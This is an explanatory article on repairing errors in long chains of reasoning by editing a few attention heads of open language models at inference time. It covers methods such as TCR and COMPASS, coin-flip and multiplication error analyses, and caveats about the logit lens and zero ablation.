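# Correcting multi-step reasoning errors by editing a few attention heads at inference time

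## What is an attention head, and how can it be edited while the model runs?

Head editing changes what a language model writes by altering a few of its internal parts, called attention heads, while it generates text. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same. Researchers first made such edits to learn what individual heads contribute, and by 2026 several groups were using them to repair reasoning. One target was the long calculation or deduction in which a model carries out the same simple step correctly many times and then gets one wrong. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, traced such failures in open models and built Test-time Correction of Reasoning (TCR), which switches off single heads when the model's next word is uncertain.

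### Tokens, layers and a running total

A language model handles text as tokens. A token may be a whole word or a smaller piece of one, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). Qwen2.5-7B, the model used for much of the TCR analysis, has a vocabulary of 151,643 ordinary tokens (Qwen Team, 2024, *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*). Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass, so a 300-token answer takes 300 forward passes. Head edits happen inside forward passes, so an experimenter can apply an edit at one token and drop it at the next.

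In a forward pass, each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Every layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of heads that run in parallel and bring in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it, so the vector at a given position is a running total of the original token and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all the layers exchange information through it. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the total at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and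 the scores become probabilities.

A head works as follows. It multiplies the residual stream at the current position by one learned matrix to get a query, and the residual stream at every position so far by another to get keys. The dot product of the query with each key, suitably scaled, gives that position a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one: scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then takes the weighted average of a further set of vectors, the values, and a last matrix widens that average to the full size of the residual stream. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the head's output at position i is

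output_i = Σ_j w_ij · x_j · W_V · W_O

where x_j is the residual stream at position j, w_ij is the weight that position i gives to it, and W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices. Researchers say that a head "attends to" a token with a large weight, "reads" from there and "writes" here. All three words are shorthand for this arithmetic.

One whole layer then updates the residual stream like this:

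h_next = h + (a_1 + a_2 + … + a_H) + m

Here h is the residual stream coming into the layer, a_1 to a_H are the outputs of the layer's H heads, and m is the output of the feed-forward block. The heads in a layer all take the same h as input and don't use each other's outputs, so deleting a_3 leaves every other term in the bracket unchanged.

Removing a_3 does change m and everything in the layers above, because the feed-forward block takes in the total after the heads have added to it. (Each block also rescales its input first, a step called layer normalisation, which the equation leaves out.) Researchers can calculate how much a head's own term directly raises or lowers a given token's score, because the final scores come from a sum too. But when they delete the head and compare the model's probabilities before and after, the difference includes the head's indirect effects through later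 blocks. A head in the first layer may add almost nothing directly to a token's score and still determine which token the model outputs.

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with 28 heads each, or 784 in all, so ten heads are about 1.3% of the total. The heads in a layer share four sets of keys and values, seven heads to a set. Each head still has its own queries and output, so an experimenter can edit it separately.

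### Instruction tuning and chains of thought

Most of the models in these experiments are instruction-tuned. A base model has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests paired with good responses. These responses come from human experts, larger models or the model's own improved output, according to the survey *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Developers often add training on people's preferences between responses. The InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) had the same architecture as GPT-3 and differed only in this extra training. Qwen2.5's developers instruction-tuned it on more than a million examples, including step-by-step mathematical solutions, and then applied two stages of reinforcement learning.

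Tuning adjusts the weights inside the heads but adds no new heads, and it may not change their overall behavior much. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how concentrated each head's attention was and how large its output was. They found nearly the same distributions in tuned models as in their base models. But these distributions cover all the heads, so a particular head could change its role without noticeably changing them.

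The errors at issue occur in a chain of thought, the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that large models solved more problems when the prompt included a few examples with the steps written out. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the prompt contained an example that gave only the answer, the model answered 27. When the example included the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. At the time, this helped only models of around 100 billion parameters (a parameter is a single weight), and smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps. Instruction-tuned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters now routinely write usable steps.

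When Wei and colleagues had the model give its answer before its reasoning, it did about as well as with no reasoning at all. The model needs to write the steps before it answers because each step becomes input for what follows. An error in one step therefore carries into later ones. If a model is following a coin through a series of flips and writes "tails" instead of "heads", every later step starts from the wrong side of the coin.

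### Four kinds of edit

The bluntest edit sets a head's output to zero, so that a_3 = 0 in the sum above. Researchers call this a knock-out, and TCR uses it. *Cognitive Mirrors* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly softer version that multiplies the head's values by a small number such as 0.001.

Another option is to keep the head's output and add a fixed vector to it. In COMPASS, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) record each head's activity on questions the model gets right and on questions it gets wrong, and use the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then add a multiple of that direction to the output of selected heads. The added vector does not depend on the head's current output.

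Projecting out a direction, by contrast, makes a change that depends on the head's current output. In *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026) find the few directions along which a head's output differs most between wrong and correct solutions. During generation, they measure how far the output has moved along those directions from its average in correct solutions. If it has moved past a set threshold, they subtract some or all of that movement and leave the rest of the output unchanged. Both this edit and the fixed vector act on the head's short internal vector, often 64 or 128 numbers long, before the last matrix widens it.

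Reweighting acts earlier still, on the scores that determine where a head attends. In the example with three tokens, setting the first score to minus infinity changes the weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0, 0.73 and 0.27. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) applies this to logic puzzles in which every rule has a label such as "Rule8". In selected heads, it strengthens the link between a label and the text of its own rule, and it can also cut the label's links to the other rules. PASTA, an older method reviewed in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025), similarly makes instructions more prominent by lowering the weight of all other text in a chosen subset of heads.

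All these edits work "without retraining" only in the sense that the model's weights stay frozen. TCR relies on a small second model, trained to pick which head to switch off. COMPASS requires no extra training, but it needs problems with known answers so that the model's attempts can be marked right or wrong. The projection method needs a right and a wrong solution to the same problem; up to eight solutions were sampled per problem, and problems that did not yield one of each were discarded. Reweighting needs a prompt with labelled rules and a person to judge beforehand which links should be strong. All the methods also need access to the model's internals, so the experiments use open-weight models, which anyone can download, mostly ones with between 4 and 14 billion parameters.

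### Where the idea came from

*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) gave early evidence that a trained model can do without many of its heads. Michel and colleagues switched off the heads of an English-to-French translation model one at a time. Only eight of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, the part that processes the English sentence, made a statistically significant difference to translation quality. For four of those eight, the translations were slightly better without that head. The gains were at most a quarter of a point on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, on which the intact model scored 36. They then removed more and more heads together, starting with the least important. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads, and the language model BERT about 40%, before performance dropped sharply.

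A smaller share of heads seems to be dispensable in more recent models. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested 14 of them, identifying the heads that looked inactive on each input, usually by the size of their outputs. On average, they could zero 12% of the heads and stay within 1% of the original accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the tuned version of the model described above, the figure was 5.76%, or about 45 of 784 heads. MMLU is also a lenient test because it scores a single prediction at the end of each question, so it could easily miss a head that matters only at the thirtieth step of a derivation.

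The effect of suppressing attention heads depends heavily on the heads chosen. When Ma and colleagues suppressed the heads they had linked to retrieving information in Llama-3.1-8B, only 8% of the model's answers to retrieval questions stayed close to the originals, compared with 85% when they suppressed the same number of random heads.

Removing a head that the model does not need will not correct its mistakes. TCR depends on a head whose removal makes the right token more likely. Michel and colleagues (2019) found four heads that slightly harmed translation, but this is a weak precedent because they averaged over a whole test set, whereas the claim behind TCR concerns particular tokens in particular problems.

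Steering individual heads goes back to 2023, when Li, Patel and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Intervention*, added fixed vectors to a limited number of heads to push LLaMA models towards truthful answers. A constant push suits truthfulness because users want it throughout an answer, but it may not suit reasoning errors. The developers of the projection method argue that a solution can be correct for many steps before one goes wrong, and that a correction applied throughout may spoil the correct steps. Correcting only the error requires knowing where in the chain it occurs.

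## Where in a long chain of reasoning do the errors occur?

Li and colleagues divide a chain of thought into reasoning hops. A hop is one step of the procedure, such as working out which side of a coin is up after one flip. Hop generalization means solving problems that follow the same procedure as those in the training data but need more hops. Multiplying a 3-digit number by an 8-digit one takes the same skill as multiplying two 2-digit numbers, yet accuracy falls sharply as the number of hops increases. The longer problems are still well within the amount of text a model can process, so that limit doesn't explain the drop. Because developers rarely publish their training data, it is hard to tell when a problem needs more hops than those in training, so the researchers lengthened the problems and tracked the fall in accuracy.

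### Seven tasks of adjustable length

Each of the seven tasks has a fixed procedure and a length that the experimenter can set. In coin-flip parity, the model reads 10 to 50 events in which a named person either flips a coin or leaves it alone, then says which side ends up on top. In last-letter concatenation, it joins the last letters of 2 to 10 words in order. In multi-digit multiplication, it multiplies a three-digit number by a number with two to six digits. In chained addition and subtraction, it works through 10 to 50 numbers, all below 100. In object counting, it totals the items in 10 to 50 sentences such as "Gregory picked up 6 watermelons."

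The last two tasks come from programming exercises, and the prompt includes the Python code to follow. In folder navigation, the model tracks how deep it is in a folder tree after 10 to 30 moves. In counting students, it gets the start and end times of 5 to 20 homework sessions and works out how many students are doing homework at a given moment. The researchers filled all seven tasks with random names and numbers to make it unlikely that a model had already seen the answers.

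### Eight ways to lose track of a coin

A correct answer to a coin problem states the starting side, gives one line to each event and then reports the final side. Li and colleagues list eight errors:

| Error | Correct text | Wrong text | Where it can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial state | The coin starts heads up | starts tails up | Once, at the start |
| 2. Name | Matthew doesn't flip | Alexander doesn't flip | Every event |
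| 3. Action | Ethan flips | Ethan doesn't flip | Every event |
| 4. State recall | Coin remains heads up | remains tails up | Events without a flip |
| 5. State update | Coin becomes tails up | becomes heads up | Events with a flip |
| 6. Too few hops | 50 lines for 50 events | Fewer than 50 | The chain as a whole |
| 7. Too many hops | 50 lines for 50 events | More than 50 | The chain as a whole |
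| 8. Final state | The coin ends up tails up | ends up heads up | Once, after the last event |

Writing the wrong name can lead to further errors, even though the result doesn't depend on who flips the coin. Each line gives the name before the action, so a model that writes a name from elsewhere in the list may then copy that person's action, or continue from that point and skip several events.

### Why the first error matters most

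For a problem x with hops r_1 to r_n and final answer y, the probability of an entirely correct response is a product:

p(r_1, …, r_n, y | x) = p(r_1 | x) · p(r_2 | x, r_1) · … · p(r_n | x, r_1, …, r_{n−1}) · p(y | x, r_1, …, r_n)

Each factor is the probability of getting one hop right, given the problem and the correct hops before it. This is the chain rule of probability, so it holds however the model works. One failed hop is enough to make the response wrong, so Li and colleagues looked for the first wrong token in each failed chain and examined the model at that point. Focusing on one token was also practical, because tools such as knock-outs explain the prediction of a single token, and these answers are hundreds of tokens long.

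After the first error, it is not obvious what should count as a mistake. If a model gets the coin wrong at event 20 but handles every later flip correctly, it has made only one mistake, yet all its remaining lines are wrong. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B work through 400 records one at a time and number its answers. It made no numbering errors in 20 runs, or 8,000 answers. Serval then added 10 to a single number in the model's own history, and in all 20 runs the model continued counting from the wrong number. In another test, Serval put irrelevant text before every record, and the model eventually lost count in every run. Of the 8,000 numbers, 5,072 were wrong, but only 20 of those were first errors, one per run.

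Inherited errors are common in more realistic work too. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), where models analyze data over many turns, the largest group of long-horizon failures consisted of turns that were correct in themselves but started from a wrong earlier result.

Studying first errors can't show what would have happened next if the model had got the failed hop right. A chain repaired at hop 20 may still fail at hop 35.

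### The arithmetic of a 50-hop chain

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 46.2% of the 50-hop coin problems right. If every hop succeeds independently with the same probability p, and we ignore the final copying step, then p^50 = 0.462, which gives p ≈ 0.985. An error rate of about 1.5% per hop is therefore enough to make more than half of the chains fail. Cutting that rate by a third, to about 1.0%, would raise accuracy by about 14 points, to 0.9898^50, or about 60%.

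*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) shows that, under the same assumptions and if the model never corrects itself, its chance of finishing without error falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is its accuracy on each step. The chance falls to 50% after about 45 hops at the original error rate and 67 at the reduced one.

These calculations treat 46.2% as the share of chains without a mistake. A chain with a mistake can still end on the correct side of the coin, since there are only two. If the score depended only on final answers, 46.2% would be no better than guessing.

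The estimate of 60% still holds if the error rate varies along the chain, because removing a third of the errors at every position raises accuracy to roughly 0.462^(2/3), or 60%. The estimate would be too high if the errors clustered in certain problems. For example, if 46.2% of the problems had no errors and each of the others had a dozen, removing a third of the errors at random would barely change accuracy.

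### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Errors in real chains aren't independent, because a model that has made mistakes is more likely to make others. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. On each turn, the model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models, which had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

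The researchers also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This score fell over the run too, so inherited errors can't be the whole explanation.

To test whether the models simply cope badly with long text, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even with an error-free history, so length alone reduces accuracy. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled the length almost perfectly but still did worse when the history contained errors. Asking models to write out their steps didn't remove the effect.

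Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, found a similar effect in a task with independent steps. The model rewrites a DNA sequence by swapping A with T and C with G, so an early mistake doesn't change which letter is correct later. Yet when the researchers corrupted earlier letters, the model made more errors on later ones. The share of errors in the whole answer so far had about twice as much effect as the share in the last ten letters. Length had a separate effect, nearly all of it within the first 67 letters.

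The size of the effect in everyday use is less clear. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, ran Qwen3-8B as an agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household. It succeeded in 40.1% of the runs without failed actions and in 6.7% of those where failures took up at least 40% of the record. Harder tasks may explain much of this gap, since they also cause more failed actions. When the researchers inserted failed actions into otherwise identical runs, success fell by only 1.9 to 3.8 points more than when they inserted neutral text of the same length. However, they inserted at most three failures, so a longer string could do more harm.

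Reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, may be partly protected from the effects of their earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in the thinking versions of Qwen3, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. But in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) found that abandoned attempts in a reasoning model's chain of thought biased later steps, and that deleting those attempts raised accuracy. The two results are compatible because Sinha's models saw their earlier answers but not the thinking behind them, whereas Feng and colleagues studied failed attempts within a single stretch of thinking.

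Self-conditioning doesn't change the probability that the whole chain is correct, because each factor in that product assumes the earlier hops were right. It matters after the first error. An edit made a few hops late has to deal with both a wrong coin and a model that is now more likely to err again.

### A few kinds of error dominate

Li and colleagues defined between five and nine error types for each task and found that one or two of them usually accounted for most of the failures. They call these the key error types. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the following results on long problems:

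| Task and length | Accuracy | Key error types | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip parity, 50 events | 46.2% | Wrong name | 78.6% |
| Multiplication, 3 by 6 digits | 40.0% | Wrong digit; wrong shift to the left | 96.3% |
| Last-letter concatenation, 10 words | 2.0% | Letters joined wrongly | 52.1% |
| Folder navigation, 30 moves | 53.0% | Wrong move; wrong calculation | 56.4% |
| Chained addition and subtraction, 50 numbers | 41.0% | Wrong operation recalled | 76.3% |
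| Object counting, 30 sentences | 52.0% | Wrong name | 96.2% |
| Counting students, 20 students | 1.5% | Wrong time; wrong judgment of whether it is in range | 100% |

On the coin task, about 42 of every 100 chains went wrong at a name and about 12 at something else. Every line contains a name, but actions and states are also frequent, and if errors were equally likely at all of these places, names would account for only about a third of them.

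The model makes much the same kind of mistake when it uses the wrong digit in multiplication, skipping a digit of the second number and multiplying by the one after it. In six of the seven tasks, at least one key error is fetching the wrong item from the problem. Attention heads fetch information from earlier text, so it makes sense to look for the cause there. The model is also less certain of its next token at these points, and TCR uses this uncertainty to decide when to act.

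These errors also explain most of the decline on longer problems. When Li and colleagues lengthened the coin, multiplication and object-counting problems, the key errors increased while the others stayed roughly level. Serval found a similar pattern in the 400-record runs, where the model also had to flag any record it had seen before. Flagging errors rose from about 0.2% of records in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The additional errors were missed repeats of records seen at least 150 records earlier and new records wrongly flagged as repeats. The model was no worse at spotting recent repeats.

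Errors are less concentrated in last-letter concatenation. The most common mistake, adding the new letter incorrectly to the growing string, accounts for only 52.1% of them. The rest include wrong words, wrong letters and the wrong number of steps, so a repair aimed at the joining step would leave nearly half of the errors uncorrected. Errors are similarly spread out in folder navigation, where the two most common types together account for 56.4%.

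Models also differ in where they fail. On the 50-hop coin task, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct got 71.0% right, and 72.4% of its errors came at the very end, when it copied the final state into its conclusion, so an edit tuned to name errors would do little for it. About 92 chains in 100 reached the last line intact, which works out at 99.8% accuracy per hop, and nearly a quarter of those then failed at the copying step. Spreading all the failures evenly over the 50 hops would understate the per-hop accuracy, giving 99.3%.

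The errors were easy to sort because the answers all had the same format. The prompts contained worked examples with a standard solution, so each name, action and state appeared in a predictable place, and the position of a wrong token identified the type of error. Li and colleagues based these solutions on the models' own most frequent answers, so the format was similar to what the models already wrote. The format still affects which errors are possible, since a model that only counted the flips wouldn't write any names and so couldn't get one wrong.

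Free text is much harder to classify. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for the origin of the failure in 95 runs by teams of AI agents. They had a language model read each run and fill in a 38-field record, following four pages of instructions. It typically placed the origin about 18% of the way through the run. Human annotators had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of these runs, and in 37 of those 88 the model chose an earlier step. Some of the difference comes from the definitions, because the annotators marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, while the model looked for the earliest fault that led to it.

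## How are the heads behind an error found, and is the account of what they do right?

Suppose a model working through a coin problem writes "Alexander" where the next name in the list is "Matthew". Any of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could have influenced that token. To find the ones that mattered, Li and colleagues used two standard methods, translating vectors from inside the model into token probabilities and switching off heads one at a time to see how the output changed.

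### The logit lens and the knock-out effect

A model normally applies its final matrix, the one that produces the token scores, only after the last layer. With the logit lens, researchers apply that matrix to a vector from somewhere in the middle:

lens(v) = softmax(v · W_U)

W_U is the final matrix, and v can be the residual stream after any layer or the output of a single head. When v is the residual stream, the lens gives roughly the probabilities the model would output if it skipped its remaining layers.

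The knock-out effect is the difference between two forward passes, one with the model intact and one with a head's output set to zero:

effect = p(x) − p(x | head = 0)

Here x is the text so far and p is the full list of next-token probabilities, so a head has a separate effect on each token. Suppose that without one head, the probability of "Alexander" drops from 0.80 to 0.15 and that of "Matthew" rises from 0.15 to 0.75. The head's effect is +0.65 on "Alexander" and −0.60 on "Matthew". A head has a positive effect on tokens it makes more likely and a negative effect on tokens it makes less likely.

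For each type of error, Li and colleagues took ten places where the model had written the right token and ten where it had written a wrong one, and averaged their measurements over each set. The results below are for wrong names in the coin task.

### Heads that write the answer

An answer-writing head puts information about the next token directly into the residual stream. To find these heads, Li and colleagues took the stream h just after a layer's heads had added to it and subtracted one head's output, a. They then compared the lens probabilities of t, the token that the model went on to write:

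score = (lens(h)[t] − lens(h − a)[t]) / lens(h)[t]

A score of 0.8 means that the token loses 80% of its lens probability without that head. These probabilities are tiny until the final layers, so without the division, almost all the top heads were in the last two or three layers.

A few scattered heads scored about 0.8, mostly in layers 20 to 26 (the layers are numbered 0 to 27). When the researchers repeated the calculation with random tokens instead of the predicted one, no head averaged more than about 0.06.

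The model largely relied on the same answer-writing heads for right and wrong predictions. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads at right predictions were also in the top ten at wrong predictions, whereas two random lists of ten heads out of 784 would rarely share even one. The researchers applied the lens to the outputs of two of these heads at wrong predictions. On average, the wrong token ranked 2.47 and the right token 4.33, in a vocabulary of more than 150,000. The right name had reached the late layers, so it made sense to look in earlier layers for what had favoured the wrong one.

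### Heads that influence the choice

Processing heads act earlier and less directly, possibly many tokens before the error, so Li and colleagues knocked out each head at every position in the text, not just the last. They ranked the heads by how much knocking each one out lowered the probability of the model's own prediction, separately for right and wrong predictions.

Ten heads ranked high in both lists, eight of them in layer 0 and two in layer 3. Removing any one of these "basic heads" cut the probability of the original token almost to zero, whether that token was right or wrong. Without the basic heads, the two lists shared almost no heads. Of the remaining heads, those that supported right tokens are the correct processing heads (cp heads), and those that supported wrong tokens are the erroneous processing heads (ep heads).

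Knocking out an ep head lowers the wrong token's probability by definition, and most of the lost probability went to the right token. The ten heads whose removal raised the right token's probability most were exactly the ep heads. Removing any one of heads 0, 1 and 7 in layer 0 or head 14 in layer 13 raised it by about 0.6 on average, so it must have averaged 0.4 or less beforehand. The errors therefore weren't mainly cases where the model favoured the right token but random sampling picked another.

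Once the researchers switched off head 7 of layer 0 to repair an error, the two answer-writing heads favoured the right name. When they searched again for cp heads at the repaired predictions, 14 of the top 15 (93.3%) matched those found at predictions that had been right from the start.

Ten samples are few, so Li and colleagues tested knocking out single heads on 100 new wrong predictions and 300 new right ones from the coin and multiplication tasks. The right token's probability rose where the model had been wrong and stayed high where it had been right. However, even if none of the 300 right predictions had failed, the true failure rate could be as high as 1%. At that rate, about 40% of 50-name chains would contain an error caused by the edit, so it is safest to use the edit only where the model is likely to be wrong.

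Scanning 784 heads at every token would be far too slow for correcting errors as they occur, so a shorter list is also needed. The researchers located ep heads for every key error type in five of the seven tasks, keeping the other two, object counting and counting students, for later tests. A greedy algorithm then picked heads that appeared under as many error types as possible until the list covered every type. This gave eight candidate heads for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, nine each for Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-3, and ten for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct.

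These short lists don't by themselves show that different errors share heads. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the five tasks have only seven key error types, so even if each type had its own head, the list would have fewer than eight heads.

### Two routes in competition

Li and colleagues conclude that the model computes a right and a wrong answer at the same time. Cp heads contribute to a pathway that leads to the right token, ep heads contribute to one that leads to a wrong token, and the same late heads output whichever signal is stronger. In their account, errors occur because the ep heads amplify the wrong signal and suppress the right one.

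The evidence fits together well. Before any repair, the right name is already near the top in the late heads, and deleting one head could hardly give the model a way to find that name if it had none. The knock-out raised the name that comes next by 0.6, although a 50-event problem has many names to choose from and merely disrupting the model would not obviously favour that one. The repaired predictions also depend on nearly the same heads as ordinary right ones, which suggests that the knock-out restored the model's usual procedure.

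The researchers also hypothesize why longer problems might intensify the competition. These problems have more items to search through and more intermediate results to track, while the ep heads may follow local patterns that give the model a shortcut. Measuring the balance between cp and ep heads in 10-event and 50-event problems would test this directly.

### Labels that change with the task

Some of the overlap figures are weaker evidence than they look. The cp and ep lists share almost no heads partly because the researchers had already removed the heads essential to both. Two unrelated lists of ten heads would also share almost none.

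The 93.3% figure has a similar problem. If the top 15 heads include the ten basic ones, which any prediction needs, then ten of the 14 matches were close to guaranteed. The comparison would rest on the other five heads, of which four matched. That's still much better than chance, but it's weak evidence that the model has returned to its normal procedure.

A more serious difficulty is that a head's label can change from one task to another. Head 11 of layer 3 is a basic head in the coin task, where removing it ruins both right and wrong predictions. Li and colleagues removed the same head to correct wrong digits in multiplication. It is also one of the eight candidates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as is head 3 of layer 0, another basic head in the coin task. "Erroneous" therefore describes the effect of removing a head at a certain kind of error, not a fixed property of the head. TCR allows for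 this by choosing a head based on the text so far, but the changing labels don't fit an account in which some heads help produce the right answer and others hinder it.

### Five candidates in the first layer

All eight candidates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are in the first four layers, and five are in layer 0. A head in layer 0 gets only the tokens and their positions as input. No earlier layer has computed which event comes next or which side of the coin is up, so the head can't be passing on a wrong result for either.

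A layer 0 head could still contribute to a mistake. Layer 0 heads can link two occurrences of the same name, and names often recur in coin problems. If a head strengthened such links, later layers might more easily continue from the wrong mention of "Matthew". That would fit the suggestion that ep heads pick up local patterns, and checking where these heads attend would help test it. But this is a weaker claim than saying that they carry a wrong line of reasoning.

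The knock-out is also less precise than removing one head out of 784 suggests, because the head is in layer 0. Switching it off at every position slightly changes the input to all later layers, for every token of the problem and of the answer so far.

This objection is weaker for some other models, such as Phi-3, whose candidate heads range from layer 1 to layer 21. The later heads could be acting on intermediate results.

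### What the logit lens can miss

The evidence that the right answer is present but outweighed comes mainly from the logit lens. The lens assumes that vectors in the middle of the model encode tokens the same way as vectors at the end, which is often untrue. In early layers, its top predictions include so many uncommon tokens that *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes them as hard to trust. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens gives some tokens too much probability right up to the end of the network.

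That paper's alternative, the tuned lens, first passes each layer's vector through a learned transformation:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U · (W_layer · h + b_layer))

Researchers train W_layer and b_layer so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible, which reduces the mismatch. But according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the tuned lens skips over intermediate steps even more than the logit lens does, and both lenses show what a model is likely to predict rather than what it is computing. Li and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and plan to try the tuned lens.

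Their answer-writing heads are in late layers, where the lens should be more reliable. But they preferred their scoring formula partly because its top heads fell in the layers where the lens showed both tokens rising sharply in rank. Both measurements use the lens, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

The ranks of 2.47 and 4.33 also have a simpler explanation. A late head that copies names from the problem might attend to several neighbouring lines and write a mixture of their names. The right and wrong names would then both rank high, even if the model had no separate routes to them. Comparing them with random vocabulary tokens is too weak a test to rule this out. A better test would use other names from the same problem. If those rank nearly as high as the right name, the head is copying names in general.

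### Zero is not neutral

Knock-outs don't require the lens, but they rely on zero being a fair replacement for a head's output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect this. A head may add much the same vector on every prompt, and later layers may rely on that constant part. Setting the output to zero removes the constant part along with the part that varies, which can put the model in a state that did not occur in training.

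Several alternatives are less drastic. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the output from another prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) introduces a version that uses the constant that least harms the model's predictions. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resample ablation remove only the information that differs between prompts, and so keep the model closer to its usual states.

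The basic heads are an obvious place to try this. Six of them are heads 22 to 27 of layer 0, and removing any one was enough to ruin the prediction. Each might supply essential information about the text, or it might add a large constant that the model needs. In the second case, replacing the head's output with its average would do little harm.

Zero can also act as a push in the opposite direction. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show this with pairs of true and false statements. Let a be a component's value on the original statement, a′ its value on the opposite one, and m the midpoint between them. Setting the component to v then gives a dose of

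λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

The dose is +1 if the component keeps its own value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 if it takes its value for the opposite statement. Suppose the component is at 6 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one. The midpoint is 4, so setting the component to zero gives a dose of 2(4 − 0)/(2 − 6) = −2. A researcher who zeroes the component to remove the signal has instead pushed it well past its value for the false statement. The dose also differs between pairs, so the average effect of zeroing combines changes of different sizes. Ahmad and colleagues worked mainly with single neurons and a one-word verdict, but the same arithmetic applies along any direction in a head's output.

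The choice between zeros and averages sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages, compared with about 6% for five random heads. The model therefore needed information that those heads carried. A similar comparison for ep heads would have to measure how many errors each method corrects, rather than how much performance falls.

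### Other parts of the model react

Later parts of the model can partly undo the effect of a knock-out. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how another attention layer compensates when researchers disable one. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same for individual heads. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

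The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token and was sometimes larger than the head's original contribution. In those cases, the model did better without a head whose own output supported the right token, so that head would look like an ep head in a knock-out test.

One cause is the rescaling step before the final matrix. The model divides the residual stream by its overall size, S. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model scales up everything that remains. If the new size is S′ and no later layer changes its output, then

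change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · old score + (S/S′) · change in the head's own contribution

If the right token has a score of 10, a head contributes 0.5 of that, and S/S′ is 1.1, removing the head changes the score by 0.1 × 10 − 1.1 × 0.5 = +0.45. Rushing and Nanda saw increases like this when they zeroed a helpful head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small research model. But rescaling alone can't explain the repaired coin errors, because in the last step it multiplies all the scores by the same factor and so can't move the right token ahead of the wrong one.

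Ahmad and colleagues offer a more general explanation, in which the apparent compensation was there all along. Some components permanently work against others, and removing one side releases the other. They fitted the contribution E of each later component with a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the disturbed component, and γ is negative for a counterweight. Of the 81 components the researchers tested across four models, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one neuron in the last layer went from opposing the right verdict to supporting it as they weakened and then reversed the main signal.

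This lends some support to the competition account, since opposing signals seem to coexist in an intact model. But it also means that silencing a head can boost the right token even if that head never carried a specific error, because the boost may come from an opposing signal elsewhere in the model.

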